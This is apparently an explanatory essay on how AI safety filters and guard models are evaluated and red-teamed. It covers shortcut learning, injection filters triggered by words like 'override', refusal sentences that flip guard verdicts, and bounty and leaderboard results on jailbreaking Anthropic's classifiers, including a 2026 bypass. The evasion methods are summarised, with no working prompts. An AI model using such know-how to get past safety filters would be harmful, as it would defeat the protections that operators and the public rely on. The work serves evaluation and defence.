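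The bound is seldom useful in practice. People rarely write the same long message twice, so nobody can estimate d reliably from samples of real text. The bound also covers errors across all traffic, while operators worry most about harmful exchanges the classifier misses. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the harmful exchanges could change completely while d stayed at about 0.00001. The classifier's recall could then fall from 95 percent to zero with almost no change in the overall error rate.

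*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal statement of this problem for filters on language models. Training minimises R_D, the classifier's average loss over the training distribution D. The answers to a user's prompt h come from a different distribution, so the loss that matters to that user is R_h, the classifier's average loss over those answers. A chatbot's filter therefore has to work on a different distribution for each prompt.

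A classifier can fail on new cases if it learns a shortcut, a surface feature that goes with the right label in the training data but does not cause it. On an internet forum, for example, toxic comments may contain more grammatical mistakes than polite ones. A classifier trained on the forum could learn to look for mistakes, and would then let through grammatically perfect toxic text from a language model.

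Zheng and colleagues assume that the correct label depends only on the text. This assumption fails when an operator changes the rule, for example if the shop switches from wording A to wording B.

### Why the texts change

Some of the difference between P and Q comes from new users, who bring new topics and languages. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 filters and language models, measured the effect of language by translating harmful requests into languages with little text on the internet. The open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5 percent of the English requests and 87.4 percent of the translated ones. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, caught 92.9 and 73.9 percent. The comparison is approximate because the translated set left out some of the English requests.

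The texts also change when the operator replaces the guarded model, because models write differently. Llama Guard 2's calibration, for example, varied greatly between the ten models whose answers it judged. Waibl and colleagues found a related effect by accident. In their first run, Ministral 3B beat all the other systems, with a detection rate of about 97 percent. This made them suspicious, because a modified model from the same company, Mistral, had written 380 of the test prompts. They had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, and Ministral's overall rate fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' rates hardly changed. The other prompts stayed the same, so Ministral's detection rate on the 380 must have fallen by roughly 9 percentage points.

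The researchers think Ministral had picked up statistical traces of a related model's writing. This is only one case, but it suggests that a test written by a related model can make a filter look better than it is.

People who adapt to the filter cause a different kind of shift, because Q then depends on the classifier. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it until it passes, so the harmful requests that reach the guarded model are increasingly the kinds of text the classifier handles badly. No fixed collection of texts can represent this adaptation, so developers also use red-teaming.

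### Training for the same performance everywhere

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to train on several sources, which they call environments, and look for a classifier that works equally well in all of them. A link between grammar and toxicity might hold on Reddit but not in the comments of the *New York Times*. A classifier that relied on it would do better on one site than on the other. One of the methods they tried, V-REx, penalises such differences:

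L = Σ_e R_e + β × Var(R_1, …, R_m)

R_e is the loss in environment e, and β controls the size of the variance penalty. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two environments, and another has 0.45 in both. Ordinary training selects the first classifier, because its total loss is 0.8 instead of 0.9. With β set to 10, the first classifier's variance of 0.04 adds 0.4 to its total, raising it to 1.2, so training selects the second.

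The method needs environments in which the shortcut differs, but developers rarely know what the shortcut is. Zheng and colleagues propose destroying the meaning of each text, for example by scrambling its words, and training a classifier on what is left. If the label depends on word order, any success this classifier has must come from surface features. Developers can then use its predictions to divide the texts into environments.

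In an artificial test, the researchers had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless comments in the test data. They also changed a quarter of the training labels to make the classifiers more likely to treat mistakes as a sign of toxicity. The ordinary classifier got 6 percent of the test comments right and the best invariant one got 16 percent. Both did far worse than guessing, so the penalty reduced the classifier's reliance on grammatical mistakes but did not eliminate it.

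They then trained classifiers on comments from a news platform and tested them on text written by GPT-3. None of the methods clearly beat ordinary training when the researchers chose β using the training data. When they used labelled samples of GPT-3's text to choose it, one version of V-REx reduced the loss on one test set from 1.02 to 0.69. A classifier that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would also have a loss of 0.69. The F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, well within the variation between runs. The classifier had mostly become less confident in its wrong answers. A developer who has labelled samples from the new source could also train on them, but the published results don't compare this with using the samples to choose β.

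### Guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but its accuracy on the new prompts was only 33.8 percent.

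With 145 prompts, the standard error of that result is

√(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) = 0.039

The 95 percent range extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 26 to 42 percent. Chance therefore can't explain the drop.

The mix of prompts explains some of the other models' results. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that rarely flags anything scores well when many prompts are harmless and badly when nearly all are harmful. Young reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts together, so we can estimate the share of harmful prompts it detected in each set. The ranges in the table allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

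| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same small share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may be the better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It explicitly allowed 12.5 percent of them, so it apparently gave no usable verdict on more than a third. In 11 percent of all its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the content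 it was supposed to block.

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction, so it needs another explanation. Young suspects that the model's training data included prompts from the public collections, but acknowledges that this can't be proved. The new prompts may also have been harder, because they avoided openly harmful words and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Another possibility is that Qwen3Guard's policy and Young's labels define harm differently. One of the paper's examples of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving away access. Many people would consider this a reasonable question. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, which shows that they applied the same rule to the prompts but not that Qwen3Guard's policy forbids the same things.

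Waibl and colleagues' results suggest that memorisation does not fully explain the drop. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9 percent of their 1,100 harmful prompts in strict mode, with no false positives on 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote about 300 of the harmful prompts by hand. Even if all of the roughly 56 misses were among these, Qwen3Guard would still have caught 81 percent of those hand-written prompts. But the harmful prompts were deliberately unambiguous, unlike Young's, so indirect wording and disputed labels probably account for much of the drop.

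Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Rewording the public prompts without changing their meaning would show how much Qwen3Guard's performance depends on having been trained on them. Writing plain versions of the new prompts would show how much the indirect wording matters.

### Prompt filters that react to single words

Filters against prompt injection look for text that tries to override a model's instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five such filters on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, such as "override", and then on the same prompts with those words removed.

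| Filter | Harmless prompts rejected, with the words | Without the words |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The attack words alone accounted for 30 percentage points of ProtectAI's false positive rate but less than one point of Deepset's, because Deepset rejected nearly all the prompts with or without them. Li and colleagues also report increases of up to about 50 points, but those figures compare the 113 prompts containing attack words with a different collection of harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, for example, rejected 9.1 percent of the ordinary prompts and 58.5 percent of those with attack words. It still rejected 47.7 percent of the second group after the researchers removed the words, so most of the difference must come from something else in the prompts.

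The same paper describes a shortcut based on position. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a method for resisting injected instructions. The model refused 6 percent of the questions that came first and 90 percent of those that came second. Without StruQ, the model refused 4 percent of the second questions. The researchers attribute this to training data in which attacks usually come later in the prompt. Some of the effect may be intended, because StruQ teaches a model to prioritise instructions in one part of a prompt over the rest, but it is still a problem for a customer who asks two questions at once.

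### Answers that seem safe because they contain a refusal

Guard models that check answers can make the opposite error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a public training set for guard models. Its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts include 10,651 refusals, all labelled "harmless". This happens because people who build such data often get harmless answers from a model that refuses and harmful ones from a model that doesn't. A guard model trained on the data could learn that refusal phrases make an answer harmless, whatever else it contains.

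To test this, the researchers took answers that people had labelled harmful and added a sentence of refusal, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models from six families and counted a failure if any of the three changed a model's classification from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they added neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France.

Adding a refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers changed WildGuard's verdict in 37.7 percent of cases, while adding neutral sentences changed it in 0.7 percent. WildGuard had caught only 67.4 percent of the answers before the additions, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct flags. The effect grew as the added words expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment with no refusal had no effect. WildGuard was therefore responding to the meaning of the added words, even though an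 opening refusal does not show whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

The researchers then tried to repair seven of the models without retraining them. They gave each model 300 examples in which a refusal had changed the model's verdict, along with ordinary examples of refusals and compliant answers. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the internal components involved in the error, then switched those components off permanently. These were 0.7 to 8.6 percent of the components the procedure could select.

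| Guard model | Verdicts changed by a refusal | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | – |

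The average for the seven repaired models fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The researchers developed the repair using only refusals at the start of an answer, but it also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, and on another dataset. However, they measured these results with the same three sentences they had used for the repair.

Average F1 on unaltered answers hardly changed, but some models became more likely to flag answers. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall rose from 62.4 to 77.3 percent, while its F1 rose only from 71.1 to 73.9. Calculating precision from recall and F1 shows that the share of its flags that were correct must have fallen from about 83 to 71 percent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more answers in general.

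Better training data may be a simpler solution. The two Nemotron models were trained on data from Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 harmless answers that refuse, explain or change the subject in varied ways. Refusals changed few of these models' verdicts, hardly more than neutral sentences did. These models also differ from the others in other respects, so the result doesn't prove that the data was the cause. Either remedy also requires someone to have discovered the shortcut.

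### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual way to test a classifier is to mix all the available data, set aside a random part and train on the rest. Every source then appears in both parts, so shortcuts that work in training also work in the test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some harmless and some containing jailbreaks, injected instructions or harmful requests. Fomin trained linear probes on a language model's activations and compared random splits with holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

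AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 when the data was split at random to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

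One likely reason is that the source of a prompt often gives away its label. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, including one of emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learned to recognise Enron's emails could label all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89 percent accuracy. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on a group of datasets that each contained both kinds of prompt, so this isn't the whole explanation.

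Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy on the omitted datasets by 0.7 points. One remedy removed the information in the activations that best identified which dataset an example came from. Detection then rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of this information also helps the probe recognise attacks. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the score by only 0.1 points, so the experiments don't show that shortcuts caused the gap. Missing training examples may have contributed, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a particular attack.

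Results varied widely around the average. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset about agents that use tools, but only 42.8 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A developer with several sources of data can run the same test and should look at the worst result as well as the average.

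### BELLS, and the contest between specialised and general models

A public benchmark becomes less useful as developers train on it or tune their models against it. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark that allows for this, with three groups of tests. The first would cover established failures, such as known jailbreaks. The second would cover newly emerged failures, and independent testers would keep some of these tests private to measure how well a safeguard handles problems its developers had not considered. Tests in the second group could later move to the first. The third would cover new kinds of system, such as agents.

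The researchers first built a test for agents. It contains 200 recordings of a language model playing text adventure games, and in half of them the model had been instructed to behave unethically. A safeguard has to tell the two groups apart without seeing the instructions. Judging one step at a time is not enough, because an agent might make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30. Preliminary experiments suggested that researchers could not simply use a model such as GPT-4, which moderates ordinary text well, for this task.

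*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), the follow-up study, returned to single prompts. It compared five specialised filters with general language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful, using 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 0.926 out of 1. The best specialised system, Nvidia's NeMo, which used GPT-3.5 to make its decisions, scored 0.820. The table shows the share of direct harmful requests caught in four categories, with about 30 prompts in each. It includes Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested separately.

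| System | Weapons of mass destruction | Malware and hacking | Privacy | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 63.3% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |

LLM Guard recognised about 80 percent of the jailbreaks but almost none of the direct requests. The summary table appears to have these two headings swapped, since the paper's breakdown by category shows LLM Guard near zero on direct requests. The researchers conclude that such filters detect the form of known jailbreaks and that general ability matters more than specialised training. They name this after the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to outperform specialised ones.

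The comparison was partly unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which mainly detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. A developer would normally combine them with a filter for harmful content. Asking a general model whether something is "harmful" can also miss requests that a developer wants to block. Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard both beat GPT-4 on expert advice, probably because most people wouldn't call a request for medical or legal advice harmful. The running shop would have to tell GPT-4 its rule about such requests.

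Waibl and colleagues revised the conclusion in 2026 after testing newer systems, though they tested most specialised filters only on their main task. On direct requests, Qwen3Guard scored 94.9 percent and gpt-oss-120b scored 93.5 percent, which was not a significant difference, and Qwen3Guard was almost four times as fast. A specialised filter can therefore match a general model when requests are direct and the harm categories are familiar.

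On jailbreaks, the general models still did better overall. At least half of the specialised detectors flagged 50.4 percent or more of the harmless requests written as jailbreaks. The median for general models was 14.2 percent. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9 percent of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues count these flags on harmless requests as errors, but an operator might want to block every jailbreak attempt.

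Newer general models were not consistently better at catching attacks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2, though it had a lower false positive rate (12.5 percent compared with 15.9 percent). One type of disguise got past nearly every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6 percent. For injected instructions, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1 percent with almost no false positives, while the best general model caught 69.2 percent. The researchers had asked the general models about harm, not injection, which may explain much of that gap.

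### What each kind of test can show

Each way of choosing test cases changes some things between training and testing and leaves others the same.

| Test cases | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same data | The classifier has learned this collection | Shortcuts work in the test too |
| A dataset left out of training | It works on at least one other source | The source may resemble the others, or differ from real use |
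| A type of attack left out | It recognises familiar requests in a new disguise | The requests and their format may not be new |
| A harm category or language left out | It can extend the idea of harm | The underlying model may already know the category or language |
| Newly written prompts | It doesn't depend on having seen the test | The writers decide what is new and what is harmful |
| Live traffic | It rarely disturbs real users | Nobody can count the misses |

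A random split is still worth doing, because a classifier that fails it will probably fail everywhere. Leaving a type of attack out of training makes the test harder, but researchers have to choose the sources of their texts carefully. Fomin points out that an earlier study of probes, TaskTracker, left out types of attack but took its training and test texts from the same datasets, so a probe could still have relied on the datasets' formatting. Anthropic's first classifiers passed a test of this kind, though only on ten underlying questions.

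Developers worry about dangers that nobody put in the constitution, and a test that leaves out a category of harm comes closer to that case. Anthropic did this when it tested self-assessment without fraud examples. But a truly new danger would also be missing from the model's earlier training, and researchers can't easily create a test that reproduces this.

New prompts avoid the memorisation problem, but good ones take a lot of work to write. Young's 145 prompts gave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 960. Prompts also stop being new once someone publishes them, so Dorn and colleagues propose keeping some tests private. Developers then have to trust the outside tester's labels, because they can't check whether a supposed miss breaks their own rule.

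Live traffic is the only test in which Q is exactly the distribution of interest, until the traffic changes again. It works well for measuring false positives, because staff can read a sample of the flagged exchanges and count the harmless ones. Misses are much harder to find. In the invented service, 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, and the classifier missed five of them. Staff who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding any of the five. If they found none, they could rule out only miss rates above roughly three in 10,000 exchanges, so for all they knew, the classifier could have missed as many as 3,000 harmful exchanges.

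Staff can use a second detector to find more promising exchanges to review, as Anthropic did with self-assessment. But if both detectors rely on the same shortcut, neither will flag the exchanges that exploit it.

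## Testing by people who try to defeat the filter

Attackers adapt to a filter, so the attacks that matter most may not exist until after its release. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. The results are harder to interpret than an ordinary error rate because they depend on who the testers are, how long they work and what counts as success.

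### How Anthropic runs its tests

In the protocol that Cunningham and colleagues describe, testers receive eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the guarded model should not answer. They can send the model whatever they like through its programming interface. They try to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic pays them according to how many of the questions their method gets the model to answer, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

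In their protocol, Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they assume that the dangerous users are people without scientific training. They argue that these users would need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step of making such a weapon and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so one lucky answer would be of little use to them. The argument is weaker for trained scientists, who might need help with only one step.

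Language models grade the answers that testers obtain. A version of the model without safeguards first answers each question, and another model turns these answers into a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer contains. A grader then counts how many of the points appear in the tester's answer. The answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

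This grading makes errors in both directions. In an earlier round, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the rubric. Some testers reworded a question until it asked for something harmless, and others got answers that scored points by being very long. Such reports make the filter seem weaker than it is. A rubric can also make the filter seem stronger than it is, by missing dangerous information that nobody put on the list.

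Testers have some advantages over real attackers. The grader tells them which answers were good enough, whereas a person making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also explains the system's design to them. But testers receive their reward once an answer is half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they have little reason to look for anything better. A government or a criminal group could also spend far more than $35,000.

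### What the first generation withstood

The first Constitutional Classifiers faced two tests by people and one by software, and later summaries sometimes run the results together.

Anthropic received 800 applications for the two-month bounty and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This round had ten questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten at half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail, the best tester got answers to six questions across all of their reports. This is an impressive result for a prototype, but it refused too much ordinary traffic to be a usable product.

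One report did seem to answer every question, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the tester after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this against the classifier, but an attacker would still have got the information. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded from this that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks.

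The best-known result comes from the automated test, in which the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them against the later chemical-weapons system, with and without its classifiers. The 86 percent is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model trained only to be helpful. They had also used their collection of jailbreaks to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may make the 4.4 percent slightly too low.

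A sample of prompts from the human testers gives very different percentages. With only its own safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 14 percent of these prompts, and the prototype classifiers reduced that to 0.5 percent. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent, probably because testers had changed the questions' meaning to get them past the filter. So neither 86 nor 14 percent measures how vulnerable the model is in general. The proportional reduction is more informative and is roughly similar in the two collections, about 28-fold for the human testers' prompts and 20-fold for the others.

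The third test was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It attracted 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four people got past all eight questions, all of them on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak, but it must have meant this demonstration, since the two-month bounty produced none.

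The successful methods mostly disguised the request or the answer, used role-play, or planted text meant to override the model's instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, which made the task easier than attacking a service whose operator repairs weaknesses as they appear. The result also depended on how long the demonstration ran. If it had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that 339 people had tried and none had succeeded.

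Sharma and colleagues also estimate how far partial success would get someone attempting a long process. They assume that the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as their best tester did. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. They present this as an illustration, and its main weakness is that it assumes steps succeed or fail independently. A disguise that works for one step is likely to work for similar ones, and an attacker can try again where it fails.

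### Comparing four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran further rounds of testing against four systems. The first was their own version of the original design. The other three used exchange classifiers, one alone, one in a two-stage cascade, and one in a cascade with a linear probe.

| System | High-risk findings | Testers' queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
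| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, and the researchers conclude that the last system is the most robust. The final column, which their paper doesn't include, shows how uncertain the rates are. It treats findings as rare, independent events, for which the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k:

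P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Here λ is the number of findings that testing of this size would produce on average. The interval contains every λ that would not make the actual count very surprising. For the last system, with its single finding, the lower limit is the λ at which one or more findings would have a probability of only 2.5 percent:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

The upper limit is the λ at which one or none would have a probability of 2.5 percent:

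e^(−λ) (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.57

Dividing both by 198 gives 0.0001 and 0.028 findings per thousand queries. The other rows follow in the same way.

All four intervals overlap. Systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the first and last systems is useful. Together they had 14 findings, and the last system received 22 percent of their combined queries. If both were equally robust, the last system would have had one finding or none about 15 percent of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

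The three newer systems together had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original design, they would have had eight or fewer of the 21 findings only about 4.5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the prompt and answer together helps, though it would be stronger if the researchers had planned to combine the three systems' counts before seeing the results. The counts don't show which of the three is best.

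These calculations also give intervals that are too narrow, because the queries aren't independent. A tester may send thousands of variations on one idea, and several testers may share ideas, so there can be far fewer separate attempts than queries. The rate also depends on how testers work. If a tester uses software that sends ten times as many prompts before finding the same weakness, the rate falls to a tenth although the filter is no better.

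The rounds also differed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. It gave testers the old questions with their rubrics for practice. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first round to Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Some of these changes probably made the later rounds a harder test of the filter. Others may have reduced the number of attacks reported, since a tester with an attack that works on six of the eight questions has less reason to report it if the reward is smaller.

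The time taken to find attacks doesn't show conclusively that the last system is the hardest to defeat. Its one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally difficult to attack. The cascade's average was 33 hours, slightly longer than the last system's 30.

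Universal jailbreaks, which got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, also became rarer. Testers found four in the original design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none in the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours. When a test finds nothing, a common rule is to divide 3 by the amount of testing to get the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. Here that is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 580 hours in less than two weeks.

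The results for the cascade depended on who tested it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in several hundred thousand queries, but the researchers disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with "substantial effort and automated tools". The footnote deserves as much attention as the table, because it shows that the bounty result does not hold for the people most able to do damage.

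### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

A finding from outside the bounty had much larger consequences in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that company staff and outsiders had both tested the safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed a public claim of a jailbreak soon after the launch.

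Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

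Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the order to concern about the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though the phrase comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting it. If the testers held this view of the old safeguards as well, it is hard to reconcile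 with the export controls, unless other officials put more weight on a single failure.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers block as a precaution.

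This comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the tasks in the report were easy, any model could do them, but the technique might also have got Fable 5 to do harder forbidden tasks that no other model could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but its announcement gives no results for attempts at harder tasks.

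Security specialists outside the company had mostly complained that the classifiers blocked harmless work, and the repair made this worse. They wanted a more permissive filter, while the US government wanted a stricter one because of the bypass.

### What the 99 percent shows about other techniques

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. But the company trained the classifier to block this technique, so the test resembles a test on a random part of the training data.

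Suppose 20 techniques get past a filter and testers have reported one. After the developer retrains the classifier, the filter blocks that technique 99 percent of the time. That figure would be the same whether the retraining had stopped all of the other 19, which could happen if they rely on the same weakness, or none of them.

A developer could learn more about whether repairs carry over to new attacks by testing a repaired classifier, without further retraining, on techniques that testers report later. If it blocks most of them, the repairs carry over. If it blocks few, the developer is fixing weaknesses one at a time, and safety depends on finding each weakness before attackers do.

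Two teams working independently could also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain. If one team finds six, the other finds five, and three weaknesses appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. The teams have found eight different weaknesses, so about two are left. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For filters, the estimate would probably be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones.

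Some outside evidence about Fable 5 appeared a month after the controls ended. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic components, then used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one this way.

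| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 |

The figure for Grok is the cost of a jailbreak that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. A jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The difference between the models is too large to be explained by small differences in method, and it shows that Fable's safeguards can recognise many new combinations of familiar techniques. This is better evidence of generalisation than the 99 percent figure. But the techniques in those combinations were already known, often from public forums, and an attack that uses none of them could still succeed.

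FAR.AI acknowledges in its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that its standard is a minimum and that meeting it does not certify a model as secure. The cost estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government could disagree about Amazon's report partly because there was no common measure of severity. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

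| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already available online |

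Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while the other two criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique implies a low score for capability gain, since even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. An official worried about breadth would want to know how many other tasks the same prompt could unlock. The scheme doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it makes clear that testing the prompt on a range of other tasks would.

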